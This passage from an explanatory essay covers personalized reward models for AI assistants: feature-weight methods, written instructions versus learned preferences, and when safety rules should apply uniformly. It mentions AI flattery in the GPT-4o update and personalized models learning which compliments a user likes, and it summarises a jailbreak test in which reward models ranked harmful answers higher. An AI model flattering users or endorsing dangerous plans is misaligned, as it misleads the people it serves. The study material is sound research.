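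Lee and colleagues' method relies more heavily on other people's data. It represents a person's taste as a range of possibilities, which narrows as the person makes more choices, and compares this range with common patterns in the population. This improved predictions for both new and existing users in tests on three datasets. But when someone has supplied little data, the answers they get depend more on what others like, as they do for Deezer's newcomers. The method also gives less weight to uncertain estimates during training, so people whose tastes combine several styles may have less influence on the shared features.

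People with unusual tastes face a further limit, similar to the one that makes some songs unreachable. LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so a personal score is always a weighted average of the feature scores. Suppose the shared model has learned two features, clarity and warmth. An encouraging answer scores 0.8 for clarity and 0.7 for warmth, and a blunt one scores 0.5 and 0.4. Ana prefers blunt answers, but the encouraging answer will score exactly 0.3 higher whatever weights LoRe gives her, no matter how many more comparisons she makes.

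Shenfeld and colleagues' version allows negative weights, which solves this problem. With a weight of 1 for clarity and −2 for warmth, the encouraging answer scores −0.6 and the blunt one −0.3, so Ana gets the blunt one. But neither version can help if she cares about something the features don't measure. For example, if two routes have the same features but only one avoids gravel, they get the same score whatever the user's weights.

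A developer could add features, but each one requires more information about each person. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from more than about six features when they had 40 comparisons per person. Six numbers are easy to estimate, but they can capture few of the differences between people. Whether bluntness becomes one of the features depends on how many other people ask for it.

Features can cause errors even when everyone agrees. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a single reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can score one answer higher even when every person prefers the other. The model has to fit all comparisons with the same few weights, so it may get a unanimous one wrong to fit the rest. The proof shows only that this can happen, and models that also learn their features may avoid some of these cases.

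Researchers still know little about how people with rare preferences fare. Shenfeld and colleagues learned the features for their volunteer test from 84 simulated users, each with two traits from a short list, such as a liking for concise answers. They explain that their method needs several people's opinions of the same pair of answers, which most datasets don't contain. A simulated population built from common traits can't show what happens to someone whose main preference is missing from the list.

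### How assistants differ from feeds

Like a feed, an AI assistant uses the same learned parameters for millions of people, and one person's feedback barely changes them. If Ana gives a thumbs-down to every encouraging answer, the next version of the assistant will probably be just as encouraging. She also doesn't know who the raters are, just as she doesn't know whose ratings move a song's vector.

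But Ana can tell an assistant what she wants. If she writes "directions only, no encouragement", the next answer can follow that instruction even if nobody else's behaviour changes. Facebook accepts written requests too, but its feed still has to find suitable posts among those people have already written. An assistant can write a new answer, so a blunt set of directions doesn't have to exist already or be popular.

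Written instructions worked less well than learned weights in a test by Shenfeld and colleagues. The instructions came from participants in PRISM, who described how they wanted an assistant to behave. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, while answers based on learned weights did so 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. A language model judged the answers on the participants' behalf, so these figures are less reliable than the volunteers' own choices. Still, people may find it easier to recognize a good answer than to describe one.

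Instructions also only help people who know what to ask for. A student who has heard of the Pell Grant can ask about it, and a well-trained assistant will explain it even if most users find the subject dull. But a student who hasn't heard of it depends on the assistant to bring it up, and the assistant learned what to bring up from other people's preferences. Searching for a song has the same limitation, though missing a song matters much less than missing out on college funding.

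Assistants have no equivalent of the list of accounts a person follows. Ana's friends therefore can't influence her answers by reposting things, but she also has fewer choices. On X she can unfollow the cycling club or switch to a chronological feed, but she can't remove a group of raters from her assistant's training or ask for the version from before they took part.

Pooled influence also changes faster in a feed, which may respond to other people's reactions within hours. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so the model's default behavior could stay much the same for weeks and then change for everyone at once. Such a change is easier to notice and reverse, and OpenAI reversed one within days, but a poor update affects everybody while it is in use.

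### When everyone should get the same rule

Developers also limit what users can change. OpenAI said that people should be able to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour "to the extent that it is safe and feasible". If someone asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, the assistant should refuse, however strongly that person wants an answer, because the instructions could harm people who aren't part of the conversation.

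An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows why such a rule should not simply be pooled with other preferences. They used a public dataset in which people had judged some pairs of answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of comparison separately and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

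| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, with one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores and a cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When one score combined the two aims, a harmful answer could rank first if it was very helpful. The model in the last row estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, and the researchers used the low end of that range. This reduced the problem with little loss of helpfulness, but the harmful answer still scored higher in more than one case in eight. The test measured the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a finished assistant.

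Flattery may need a common rule too. A personalized reward model trained on Ana's approval could learn which compliments she likes and make the GPT-4o problem worse for her. Halpern and colleagues cite concerns that personalization narrows the information people get and reinforces their existing views, and should therefore have limits. A rule against calling a dangerous plan sensible would protect Ana even when she wanted to hear that it was.

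This reasoning doesn't justify uniform answers in general. Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice to one facing friends who disagree about where to have dinner and can split up and go to different restaurants. They add that splitting up isn't always possible, for example when a government needs one system for all its citizens, and that separate AI systems with competing goals might come into conflict. But if Ana gets short answers and Marc gets long ones, neither loses anything. A developer who imposes one style on both needs a better reason than the fact that 60% of people preferred it.

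When rules have to apply to everyone, how the developer chooses them matters more, because users can't opt out. A majority of raters could be wrong about safety, as the early users of the GPT-4o update were about flattery, and a company could call a rule a safety measure when the rule mainly serves the company. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the people affected could help choose an assistant's principles through an explicit voting procedure. Ana would still have only one vote, but she could read the rule and argue against it, which she can't do with a score that a reward model learned from strangers.
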